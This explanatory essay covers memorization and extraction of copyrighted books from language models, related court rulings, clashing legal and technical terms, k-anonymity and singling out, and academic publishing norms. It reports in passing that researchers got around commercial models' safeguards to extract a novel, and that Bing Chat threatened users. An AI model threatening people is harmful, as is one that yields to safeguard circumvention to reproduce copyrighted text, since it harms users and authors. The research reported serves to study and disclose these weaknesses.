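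The technical half of the question is about memorization and extraction. A model has memorized training data if its weights encode the data well enough for the model to reproduce it closely. Extraction means getting the model to output that data. Extracting a long, distinctive passage shows that the model had memorized it, because the text has no other source. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, since a better method might succeed.

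### What an average hides

Nicholas Carlini, who led some of the first experiments on memorization, studied it as a privacy risk. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright and generative AI* (2025), he gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on patient records and then releases the model. Lawyers now cite his papers as evidence both that models infringe copyright and that they don't, which worries him.

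Researchers usually pick random passages from the training data and report the share they can extract from the model. A developer can use this average to see whether a new way of preparing the data reduces leaks. It is of little use to a judge, who has to decide whether a particular model contains a particular book.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), including Percy Liang of CRFM and Daniel Ho of RegLab, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Yet they could extract only about 0.6% of random passages in Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, from the same model. If all the books were equally long, a model could contain 1,200 of them in full and nothing of the rest, and the average would still be 0.6%. A company could nonetheless cite that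 average to present memorization as a rare bug.

Authors can make the opposite mistake. A novelist who shows that a model can recite *1984* has proved nothing about her own novel.

### The probability of a passage

In the older test, a researcher gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest in a single try, always choosing the most probable next token. But most products choose tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the passage on one try and something else on the next. Cooper and colleagues therefore use probabilistic extraction, a method that Jamie Hayes and colleagues introduced, to measure how often the prompt would produce the passage.

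A model gives every possible next token a probability that depends on all the text so far. The probability of a whole passage of m tokens is the product of these:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

Here p₂ is the probability of the second token given the opening text and the first token, and so on. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then:

p = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

As when an inspector samples training records, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in n independent draws (runs of the prompt) is one minus the chance that every draw fails:

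P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For 100 draws, this gives about 40%. Small differences in the probability of each token have a very large effect:

| Probability of each token | 50-token passage in one draw | At least once in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0014% | 0.14% |
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 40% |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 99.97% |
| 0.99 | 61% | almost 100% |

A probability of 0.5% is very high for an exact sequence of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. An ordinary sentence can continue in many ways, so a model rarely gives one exact continuation such a high probability unless it has memorized the text. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

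Researchers can measure this by feeding the real passage through the model once and reading off the probability of each token, instead of running the prompt thousands of times. They need access to those probabilities, which anyone can get from an open-weight model but not from many commercial services.

### Two hundred books and 14 models

The current version of the study covers 200 books from Books3 and 14 open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues picked 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 deliberately, including works by authors suing Meta, popular titles and obscure ones. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model 50 tokens and measuring the probability that it would produce the next 50. They then calculated how much of the book fell within passages above a given probability.

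Most models had memorized little of most books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized more than any other model they tested, most of the 200 books had less than 2% of their text in extractable passages. The exceptions were striking, as a comparison of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows:

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages at 1% or more | *Harry Potter*, passages at 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, passages at 1% or more |
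|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The developers trained all three models on Books3, so a court can't tell from the training set or the developer how much of a book a model contains. It can't tell from the model's size either, since Llama 3.1 70B is only slightly larger than Llama 1 65B.

The researchers supplied 50 tokens of the real text each time, so these percentages don't show that someone could read the book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go from Llama 3.1 70B, giving it only the first few words of the first chapter. Their search method had no randomness, so the same prompt always gave the same result. Lemley and Cooper report that the output matched 99.2% of the book, and most of the differences they inspected were in formatting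 or American spelling.

The study's controls make it very unlikely that chance explains the results for *Harry Potter*. Cooper and colleagues ran the same measurement on Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books. In a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the only extractable passages were famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on four books published in 2025, after training had ended. In one of these, a novel, apart from the copyright notice and other widely repeated text, no passage reached even a trillionth of the cut-off.

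The study probably underestimates memorization, because it counts only exact matches above a strict cut-off. It can't show how many books in Books3 a model has memorized, since half of the sample was hand-picked and the whole sample was only 0.1% of the collection. But its findings create difficulties for both sides in court. A company can't honestly say that its model holds only general statistics about language. If the extent of memorization differs for every book, authors will find it harder to bring a class action, which depends on their claims having enough in common.

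### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to their models can add refusals and filters that an open-weight model lacks. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether these stop extraction. They recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, in a single run for each model:

| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get around its safeguards? |
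|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers counted only stretches of matching text long enough to be convincing evidence of memorization. They used different settings for each model, so the table does not rank the models. *Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Of the 11 in-copyright books they tried, they extracted only two almost in full from Claude, and most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

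Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's app by the end of November, but the method still worked on some of the other systems when the 90 days ended. A lawyer could use these results to dispute the claim that safeguards make memorization harmless. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because customers seldom try to make a chatbot reproduce a novel.

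In March 2026, Liu, Mireshghallah, Ginsburg and Chakrabarty made a stronger claim in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Jane Ginsburg is a professor of copyright law at Columbia, so this project also joined the two fields. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested each on 81 books that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. They reported that the models could then reproduce as much as 85% to 90% of a book. *Once more, with feeling*, an article in the freelance journalists' newsletter The Freelance, announced research that "ought to settle the issue" of whether AI makes copies.

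After prospective plaintiffs asked him about the paper, Cooper published *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) in September, in which he calls the earlier paper's headline measurement invalid. His main objection is that it counts any match of five words, when the usual standard is 50 tokens. Under the formulas for probabilistic extraction, if each word has a 40% chance of matching, a model will match five words in a row about 1% of the time, and has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. For 37 words in a row, or roughly 50 tokens, the chance in 100 attempts is about one in five trillion.

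He also objects that the inputs described what happened in each passage, so a model might rebuild a short phrase from the description. Liu and colleagues removed exact five-word overlaps with the input, but not phrases that a model could assemble from words scattered through it.

Liu and colleagues' controls don't settle the matter. They ruled out imitation of an author's style by fine-tuning models on novels by Haruki Murakami and testing them on other writers' books, but the inputs still described the passages. They also fine-tuned models on invented stories. GPT-4o's score for Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* then rose to 19.4%, from 6.3% before any fine-tuning, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. Liu and colleagues described extraction in this experiment as near zero. Cooper replies that if a score of 19.4% means almost nothing in a control, it can't mean a fifth of a book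 in the main results.

I think he is right about the headline figure. Liu and colleagues could have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, as Cooper and co-authors did with Llama. Without that control, nobody can say how much of a score reflects memorization. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported score was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched its own passage for more than 20 words.

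But Cooper accepts the longest matches, one of which ran to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. He also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal a great deal of hidden memorization in commercial models. He has his own work on the same subject to defend, so a reply from Liu and colleagues would be more useful than another opinion, and the missing control would be more useful still.

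*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also suggested that the extracted text could substitute for the books, which matters for fair use, the American defence that allows some copying without permission. Cooper answers that the matches are scattered fragments, which a reader would need the original book to find and put in order. He estimates that the outputs from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. This is a good argument about lost sales, but it doesn't help decide whether the model contains a copy.

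### From encoded text to a legal copy

The legal argument began with an attempt to describe how a generative AI product is made. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, call the process a supply chain. It starts with the writing of a book, continues with the book's conversion into data and the training and fine-tuning of a model, and ends with a finished product and its outputs. They discussed the work at a conference of privacy lawyers and at the GenLaw workshop, part of a machine learning conference.

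The idea is useful because different people may make different copies at each stage. One person assembles a collection of pirated books, a company trains a model on it, another company downloads the weights, and a customer asks for a chapter. A judge who asks only whether "AI" infringes copyright would treat these acts as one. In an explainer for GenLaw, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann say the framework shows the very many places where copyright matters.

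Cooper and Grimmelmann then turned to the model itself in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024). They argued that if a model can reproduce a work, its parameters must encode that work, since a model "is not a magical portal" to some other source. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. Like a work in a model's weights, a film on a hard drive can't be read directly, but the drive still contains a copy. On this view, a filter that hides the model's output doesn't remove the copy from the weights.

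The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG (a compressed image) of the web. Cooper and Grimmelmann pointed out that some parts of the image are much sharper than others. A model may keep every sentence of a few books but only a vague impression of most.

Lemley and Cooper accept that memorized text is in the weights, but argue that courts are likely to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Courts cannot simply apply the definition in the US Copyright Act, because it contradicts itself. Under that definition, a work is fixed when someone embodies it in a copy "by or under the authority of the author". Read literally, this means that an unauthorized copy isn't a copy, a problem that courts have ignored.

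Lemley and Cooper reason from older technologies. A compressed music file is a copy even if some of the sound is missing, because a computer can reliably rebuild the song from it. Microsoft Word contains every letter in *Harry Potter* but not the book, because someone would have to type the whole text to get it out. The difference is how much of the work a person must already have to retrieve the rest. A few words are enough to retrieve *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B, so they think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy. Thousands of attempts produce nothing close to *Sandman Slim*, so they think a court probably wouldn't find a copy of that book.

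The difficult cases are books whose text a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the one matching output in a thousand attempts was already in the model, it might seem that the other 999 were too, and a model could write more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. But the memorized passage may be 100,000 times more probable than any of the alternatives, which makes it different in kind from them. Lemley and Cooper recognise both arguments and tentatively conclude that the law would probably not see a copy here, because the model holds the ingredients and the user's request produces the text.

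A serious weakness of this test is that the number of attempts depends on the method as well as the model. A passage with a probability of 0.1% takes about 1,000 random draws on average, but if it is the most probable continuation, a search with no randomness can find it, or something very close to it, at the first attempt. Lemley and Cooper exclude such passages from the difficult category, but researchers keep improving their methods. An unchanged file could therefore contain no copies in the legal sense one year and several the next, so a developer couldn't be sure of its legal status on the day of release.

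Aline Larroyed calls the comparison with stored files a fallacy and argues that memorization is irrelevant to copyright. Matthew Sag thinks that some memorization matters legally but objects that talk of compression makes people think of MP3 files. Lemley and Cooper reply that these critics are objecting to the everyday meaning of the words, and that the weights contain enough information to recover the text, whatever one calls it. The US Copyright Office goes further than Lemley and Cooper and considers anything the weights contain to be a fixed copy, even if it is hard to extract.

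### Consequences, defences and a disclosure

If a model counts as a copy of books it was trained on, companies that release its weights face greater legal risk than those that keep them private, because every download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper see no good policy reason for this difference. A court could also order a company to destroy the model, since unlearning can't reliably remove a single book.

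A company could still argue in its defence that the model makes fair use of the book, as American courts have so far mostly held for training. It could also argue that a copy nobody can practically extract is too trivial to count, though this argument would extend existing law.

Buying licences for only the memorized books would be simpler, but Lemley and Cooper say it isn't computationally feasible to identify them all. This seems right for universities but less convincing for the largest companies. The study of 200 books took 394 days of computing on a single GPU. At that rate, all of Books3 would take about 390,000 days on one GPU, or less than a month on the 16,000 chips that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Books3 is only a small part of the training data, so the company would still have much more to check.

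Lemley discloses that he has represented the defendants in three of the cases the article discusses, *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*. He had no clients as of July 2026, he says, and he and Cooper both say that the work doesn't reflect any company's views. His past clients are still relevant, because he and Cooper would prefer the law to apply only to a model's outputs and not to copies inside it, which would suit AI companies very well. But they say plainly that this isn't the current law, and their best example of a copy comes from a model made by one of his former clients.

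### The judgments in Munich and London

Two European courts ruled on the question within a week of each other in November 2025 and reached opposite results.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty Images v Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Munich Regional Court I, 11 November | High Court in London, 4 November |
| Works | Song lyrics | Photographs |
| AI product | ChatGPT | Stable Diffusion, an image generator |
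| Outputs in dispute | Lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced | None by the time of judgment |
| Ruling on the model | It contained copies | It was not an "infringing copy" |

GEMA, the German society that licenses music, had evidence that simple prompts produced song lyrics. A Munich court held that both the outputs and the memorized lyrics inside the model were infringing copies. The case against OpenAI was still under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026.

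Getty, a picture agency, had a much weaker case against Stability AI by the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty dropped its claim about training after Stability's witnesses testified that all the training took place outside the UK, and its claim about outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts in question. That left a claim about importing and distributing an infringing copy. According to Intellepedia's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, Getty argued that the model's weights were a transformed version of its photographs, while Stability replied that nobody could reconstruct the photographs from the weights.

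The judge accepted that an article is an infringing copy only if it has ever contained or stored a copy of the work, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports. She found that Stable Diffusion had never contained or stored one. On 16 December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case.

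The two judgments conflict less than they appear to, since the courts applied different laws to different models and had different evidence. Both could be right under Lemley and Cooper's test, because the lyrics were easy to extract and the London court had no extracted photographs to consider. The London ruling would be wrong, however, as a general statement about image generators, because Carlini and his colleagues extracted a training image almost unchanged from Stable Diffusion. Extracting one image doesn't show whether the model contains Getty's photographs, but a court that heard such evidence about a particular photograph might well decide differently.

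No American court has decided whether a model contains copies in this sense. Some authors argued that a model is an unlawful adaptation simply because the developer trained it on their books, but judges generally rejected this argument. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in *Bartz*. The settlement concerns books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate libraries and leaves authors free to sue over the outputs of its models.

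Meta won on fair use in *Kadrey* in 2025, and the plaintiffs are now pursuing it over how it obtained and shared pirated books. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the judges in both cases noted the lack of convincing evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' books. Researchers can now supply such evidence for some authors, but not for Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim* and gave the Meta case its name.

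## Which terms mean different things in law, policy and machine learning?

At the GenLaw workshop in July 2023, lawyers and computer scientists found that they were using some of the same words for different things. The first day was a public session at the ICML conference, and on the second about forty participants met elsewhere for round-table discussions. According to the report by Cooper and colleagues, participants often reached a common understanding only "after many false starts".

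In machine learning, "pre-training" is the first stage of training, but the lawyers assumed it meant preparing the data before training begins. A lawyer who made this mistake could read a rule about "training" as covering only the later fine-tuning.

Many of the technologists did not know that "harm" has a specific meaning in law. Someone who has not suffered a harm that the law recognises may be unable to sue in a US federal court. For example, the theft of a person's details in a data breach may not count by itself, but the cost and trouble of cancelling credit cards do. A computer scientist could therefore measure harm by counting the people whose details a model leaks, even if none of them has a legal case.

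"Privacy" causes a different problem, because both groups already know that they disagree about it. Lawyers usually judge privacy by the social norms and reasonable expectations of a particular situation. Computer scientists often prefer a mathematical definition, such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what an organisation publishes:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

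Here M is the procedure that produces the results, x and x′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, swapping one record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

Differential privacy gives a precise guarantee about one record, but people's secrets often appear in many. If twenty colleagues mention a woman's illness in their emails, removing any one colleague's emails may change a model very little. The model could satisfy the definition and still reveal that she is ill. Critics of the US census have similarly questioned whether differential privacy matches the census's broader privacy aims.

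The GenLaw participants also disagreed about deepfakes. Some privacy experts from computing asked whether a fake intimate image violates the privacy of the person it shows. Defamation lawyers thought it probably would not count as a privacy harm, though the victim could sue on other grounds.

Developers do not treat the passages that a model memorizes any differently from the rest of its training data, so the word "memorize" can mislead people by suggesting a deliberate act, like an actor learning a script. Some people also speak of image generators "memorizing" an artist's style. Researchers who measure memorization look for close copies of particular works, so their results are not evidence about style.

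"Learning" can mislead the people who supervise AI agents. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026), in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem*, accept that a model learns during training, because training changes its weights. But the weights normally stay fixed once customers use the agent. A manager who hears that the agent "learns" may expect it to improve with experience, as an employee would, and give it more freedom than its performance justifies. Some agents do keep notes from earlier sessions or receive further training, so the word is sometimes accurate.

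Their main example is Microsoft's Bing Chat, which said it loved a journalist and threatened users in February 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could make the model "confused", and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that such language made technical options harder to see, such as a separate filter on the model's answers. They admit that the limit made technical sense anyway, and that they can't show different wording would have led to different decisions. The case is weak evidence that vocabulary causes failures, though the warning about "learning" is sound.

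### What counts as AI

The definition of "AI" determines which systems a law on AI covers. Earlier research on city surveillance rules found that government employees did not think of automated licence plate readers as AI. But in a 2019 survey of 98 AI researchers, reported in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020), 80% agreed at least somewhat that the readers are AI. The figure was 93% for Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner.

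Krafft and colleagues also compared how researchers and policy documents define AI. They separated definitions that liken AI to human thought and behaviour from those based on how well it performs a task by some formal measure. Of the researchers who wrote their own definition, 72% based it on task performance. In a further survey of 86 researchers, 65% preferred an example definition of that kind. By contrast, 57% of the definitions in policy documents compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

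The first figure is shaky, since only 18 researchers wrote a definition and the two people who sorted the answers initially agreed on 56% of them. The second survey is better evidence. Krafft and colleagues repeated both surveys with people they found through social media and their own contacts. The documents are an imperfect guide to what lawmakers think, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of them.

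Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions comparing AI with humans would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. The two were easier to tell apart in 2019 than they are now, when anyone can talk to a chatbot that writes like a person. The paper instead recommended the OECD's definition, which has lasted better. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The EU AI Act later adopted a similar definition.

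### Singling out and k-anonymity

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have good reason to anonymise theirs. The test for whether a person is identifiable includes all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, "such as singling out". The regulation uses this term only once and does not define it.

In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, assessed several techniques for making data anonymous. It concluded that one of them, k-anonymity, removes the risk of singling out. A dataset is k-anonymous if every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. To achieve this, software usually replaces exact values with ranges or deletes them. In this example, k is 3:

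| Original record (ZIP code, gender, birth year) | Released record |
|---|---|
| 91015, F, 1972 | 91010–91019, F, 1970–1975 |
| 91012, F, 1970 | 91010–91019, F, 1970–1975 |
| 91018, F, 1975 | 91010–91019, F, 1970–1975 |
| 60614, M, 1988 | 60610–60619, M, 1985–1990 |
| 60611, M, 1985 | 60610–60619, M, 1985–1990 |
| 60617, M, 1990 | 60610–60619, M, 1985–1990 |

Someone looking for a neighbour in the released data can narrow the search to three rows but no further, which seems to make it impossible to single anyone out.

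Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, disagreed. They began with a simpler idea, isolation. A description isolates someone if it fits exactly one person in the original dataset. The law can't sensibly forbid isolation altogether, because it can happen by luck. Suppose a dataset covers 365 random people, and an attacker who has seen none of it guesses "born on 15 March". The chance that this fits exactly one of them is:

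365 × (1/365) × (364/365)³⁶⁴ ≈ 37%

*Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) points out that a ban on isolation would prohibit every release of data, even one that contained no information.

Luck is a much poorer explanation when the description is unusual. If it fits a share w of the population, the chance that it isolates someone in a random dataset of n people is:

B = n × w × (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹

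A description that fits one person in a million has about a 0.1% chance of isolating one person in a dataset of 1,000 people. Cohen and Nissim say that an attacker singles someone out by using the released data to isolate a person much more often than this baseline.

The table shows how such an attack works. An attacker starts with the description of the first group, which fits exactly three women in the dataset, and adds a condition that about a third of them should meet, such as "born in 1970 or 1971". If birth years are evenly spread over the six years, the chance that exactly one of the three meets it is:

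3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 44%

In this case it works, because only the woman in 91012 fits. With larger groups the chance falls towards 37%.

Real datasets can have dozens of columns, which allow more unusual descriptions than three columns do. Anonymisation software is also designed to keep each group's description as specific as possible, since vague data are less useful. If the attacker's final description fits only one person in a million, a blind guess at a dataset of 1,000 people would isolate someone 0.1% of the time, and the attack would succeed more than 400 times as often. Some methods are even more vulnerable to the attack. One sorts the records and publishes the first and last in each group as the ends of a range, so the attack always works because each end is a real record.

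Cohen and Nissim also proved that differential privacy prevents singling out, as they define it. The Working Party had said only that singling out "may not" be a risk with differential privacy, so the proofs reversed its ranking of the two techniques.

EU guidance says that identification does not require a name, which weakens the objection a lawyer could raise that the attacker still does not know who the woman in 91012 is. Cohen and Nissim add that isolating a record makes it easier to link a person to other data. Their mathematics assumes randomly sampled people, and real datasets often are not random samples. The result is still relevant because a technique that is supposed to make any data anonymous must at least work on random samples.

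The attack depends on the released descriptions being unusual, so it may fail on a table with a few broad categories. Cohen and Nissim therefore disproved the Working Party's general claim about k-anonymity, but they did not show that every k-anonymous table is unsafe.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, adopted draft guidelines in July 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) says they are meant to replace the 2014 opinion. The draft separates isolation from singling out, as Cohen and Nissim had done. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* reports that it renames the old criterion "No Singling Out" as "No Record Isolation". Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data that fail this criterion should be tested to see whether the isolated records allow people to be singled out.

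The new criterion could still fail to prevent the old problem. According to McCann FitzGerald's summary, the criterion is whether the data contain a unique combination of attributes. The released half of the table contains none, because every row appears three times, yet it makes the attack possible. Whether the criterion prevents this will depend largely on whether the final guidelines apply it only to the released rows or also to what an attacker can work out from them.

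The draft also differs from Cohen and Nissim's definition, which protects against every attacker, however much computing power they have. Sidley explains that under the draft the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. This follows from the legal test, which considers the means that people are "reasonably likely" to use.

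### Deep fakes, accuracy and robustness

The EU AI Act defines a "deep fake" as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. It also exempts AI systems from the duty to mark their output if they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's material.

Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge compared these words with how image processing works. They concluded that the Act defines deep fakes poorly, according to *SoK*, a survey of research that joins computer science and law (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025). One of their examples is Google's "Best Take", which combines faces from several group photographs so that everyone looks good. Every face in the result is real, but the moment it shows never happened. A phone owner might call that standard editing, while someone who needed the photograph as evidence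 might call it a substantial change. Meding and Sorge found it unclear whether the exemption could cover such a widely used function.

The answer depends on which alterations the public should know about, so better image analysis would not settle this. It is similar to the earlier question of whether a phone camera's automatic corrections count as AI-generated content. But a lawyer who didn't know how phones process images might never notice the gap in the definition.

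Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of "accuracy" in high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to select staff. In machine learning, accuracy often means the share of correct answers. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a system that never reports fraud is 99% accurate but useless for finding fraud. Under the GDPR, accuracy means that personal data are correct and up to date. A company could therefore meet one law's accuracy requirement and fail the other's.

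Machine learning researchers often test robustness by designing inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. The AI Act covers such inputs under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It suggests backup systems as one way to achieve this. An engineer asked for evidence of robustness might therefore supply results from simulated attacks and leave out information about backup systems.

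### Unlearning and deletion

Under the notice and takedown procedure in US copyright law, a copyright owner tells a website about an infringing file, and the website removes it. Machine unlearning differs from this apparently similar process because training spreads the effect of each example across an AI model's weights. Cooper and colleagues say that developers would have to find and cancel every effect of an example or retrain the whole model without it. They add that researchers have not agreed on what "effect" or "removal" means here.

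Someone who asks a company to delete their data might want any of these outcomes:

- **The company no longer holds the record.** It can delete the training file, but the model may still reproduce what was in it.
- **The record no longer affects the model.** Retraining without it achieves this, at great cost for a large model.
- **The model no longer reveals the information.** Even retraining may not achieve this, because other pages in the training data may contain the same facts.

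A researcher might prove that a method achieves the second outcome, and a company might then present the proof to a customer who wanted the third. The law may require only one of these outcomes, so a lawyer has to say which before an engineer can choose a method. Cooper and colleagues also warn that the information may effectively return if another developer fine-tunes the model on very similar data.

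GenLaw's participants regarded unlearning as a very young field in 2023, and largely impractical for AI systems already in use.

### Glossaries and better metaphors

A glossary is the easiest remedy, and it works well for words like "harm" and "pre-training", where one group only needs to learn what the other means. The GenLaw organisers and participants wrote one that covers machine learning, open and closed software, intellectual property and privacy law. They deliberately left "privacy" undefined because a short entry could not adequately explain such a disputed idea.

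Short definitions can also introduce new errors. The glossary describes differential privacy as adding noise (small random changes) to the individual examples in a dataset. That is one method, but the formal definition requires only that the results be sufficiently random, and many systems leave the records unchanged and add noise to the published totals. A lawyer who relied on the glossary might wrongly accuse a statistics office of falsifying its records.

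Metaphors are easier to remember than definitions, and useful if people know where they are inaccurate. Cooper and colleagues discuss the comparison of AI-generated images to collages. An image generator does not look up its training pictures and cut pieces from them, although its output can sometimes look as if it had. In a copyright case, the word "collage" would suggest, before anyone had examined the evidence, that the developer had copied something.

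Lasser-Chere and colleagues propose replacements for 37 terms, along with six questions for checking governance documents. They warn that people will repeat the old mistakes with new words if they keep the same assumptions. Replacing "learning" would probably help less than stating in each document whether the agent's weights can change after release.

### Should legal terms have formal definitions?

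A formal definition lets other people prove a claim wrong. Before Cohen and Nissim formally defined singling out, a company could say that its technique prevented it, and a critic had no agreed way to test that. But a precise definition can leave out part of what the law protects. Their definition does not cover linking two datasets or inferring new facts about a person, which the 2014 opinion also treats as risks.

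Cohen and Nissim's definition does not cover repeated releases well either. They describe two releases that are each safe by the definition. One contains a secret key derived from part of the data, and the other contains a person's record encrypted with that key. Anyone who has both can read the record. Cohen and Nissim therefore say that data must pass their test to be anonymous, but that passing is not enough. A company that advertised a pass as proof of anonymity would be misusing their work.

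Lawyers also have good reasons to leave some terms vague. American trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes efforts "reasonable under the circumstances" to keep it secret. Courts have come to expect more as computer security has improved, without any need to rewrite the law. What is reasonable can also differ between a large company and a small one. If the law had instead set a fixed formula in the 1980s, when many states adopted this wording, it would now require far too little. One lawyer at GenLaw went further and said that the mere desire to quantify a concept as complex as privacy can cause significant problems.

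Vague terms also cause problems for whoever must comply. A 2018 Australian law can require companies to help the police read encrypted messages, but not if this would create a "systemic" vulnerability or be unreasonable. Feigenbaum and Weitzner say that lawyers and computer scientists now need to work out how to judge those terms. Until they do, a company that receives a request has to guess whether these exceptions apply.

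How to handle a vague term should depend on why it is vague. Legislators may have left "reasonable" open so that its meaning could change with technology. In that case, a regulator can publish technical standards and update them, as Cooper and colleagues expect once generative AI becomes more stable. "Singling out" was vague mainly because nobody had worked out what it implied, so a formal definition was useful straight away. For "deep fake", legislators first have to decide which edited photographs the public should know about.

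## Where is joint work published, and who gets credit for it?

A law professor and a machine learning researcher who write a paper together must agree on where to send it. Law schools give the most credit for articles in law reviews, which law students usually edit in the United States. Computer science departments prefer peer-reviewed conference papers. Some teams publish a policy report instead, which rarely earns either of them much academic credit.

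### Law reviews, conferences and policy reports

In 2013, law reviews accepted two papers that Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had written with colleagues, one of them about location tracking and machine learning. His *Alternate Universes* (2013) lists the differences between publishing in law and in computer science. Simultaneous submission puzzled other computer scientists most. Legal authors send an article to dozens of law reviews at once. When one accepts it, they ask higher-ranked reviews to decide quickly, sometimes within a week, and repeat this until they are satisfied or have to answer the first offer. A computer scientist who sends much the same paper to two conferences risks immediate rejection by both.

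| | Law review | Computer science conference | Policy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who selects it** | Usually law students | Researchers in the field | The organisation that publishes it |
| **Several submissions at once** | Normal | Forbidden | Rarely an issue |
| **Timing** | Mainly February and August | Deadlines throughout the year | Up to the publisher |
| **Do the selectors know who wrote it?** | Yes, and they may see full CVs | Often not | Yes |
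| **Length** | Often 50 pages or more | About 15 pages | No common limit |
| **Order of authors** | Usually alphabetical | Usually the main contributor first | Varies |
| **Value for promotion** | High in law, low in computer science | High in computer science, low in law | Low in both |

The students who choose articles for law reviews are better at some kinds of checking than conference reviewers are, though many computer scientists distrust a system run this way. Students sent Bellovin nearly 5,000 changes and comments on one paper and gave him and his co-authors eight days to deal with them. They also expected a source, with the right page number, for every factual statement. Conference reviewers do little editing, but they have to explain their decisions and often give useful advice, while a law review's rejection may be one sentence long. A joint paper needs both kinds of scrutiny,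 because law students would probably miss a badly designed experiment and conference reviewers would probably miss a misquoted statute.

Bellovin wrote more than a decade ago and knew computer security conferences best, so some details will have changed, but the basic mismatch remained in 2022. Coupette and Hartung (2022), in *Sharing and Caring*, complained about it in computational legal studies, a neighbouring field that uses computers to study the law. The common faults they list include missing data, missing code and reviewers who are impressed by the output of algorithms they don't fully understand. They want authors to release all their data and code with the first published version of a paper, and reviewers to reject papers submitted without them. They also see an advantage in legal publishing, where scholars face fewer conference deadlines and have more time for big ideas.

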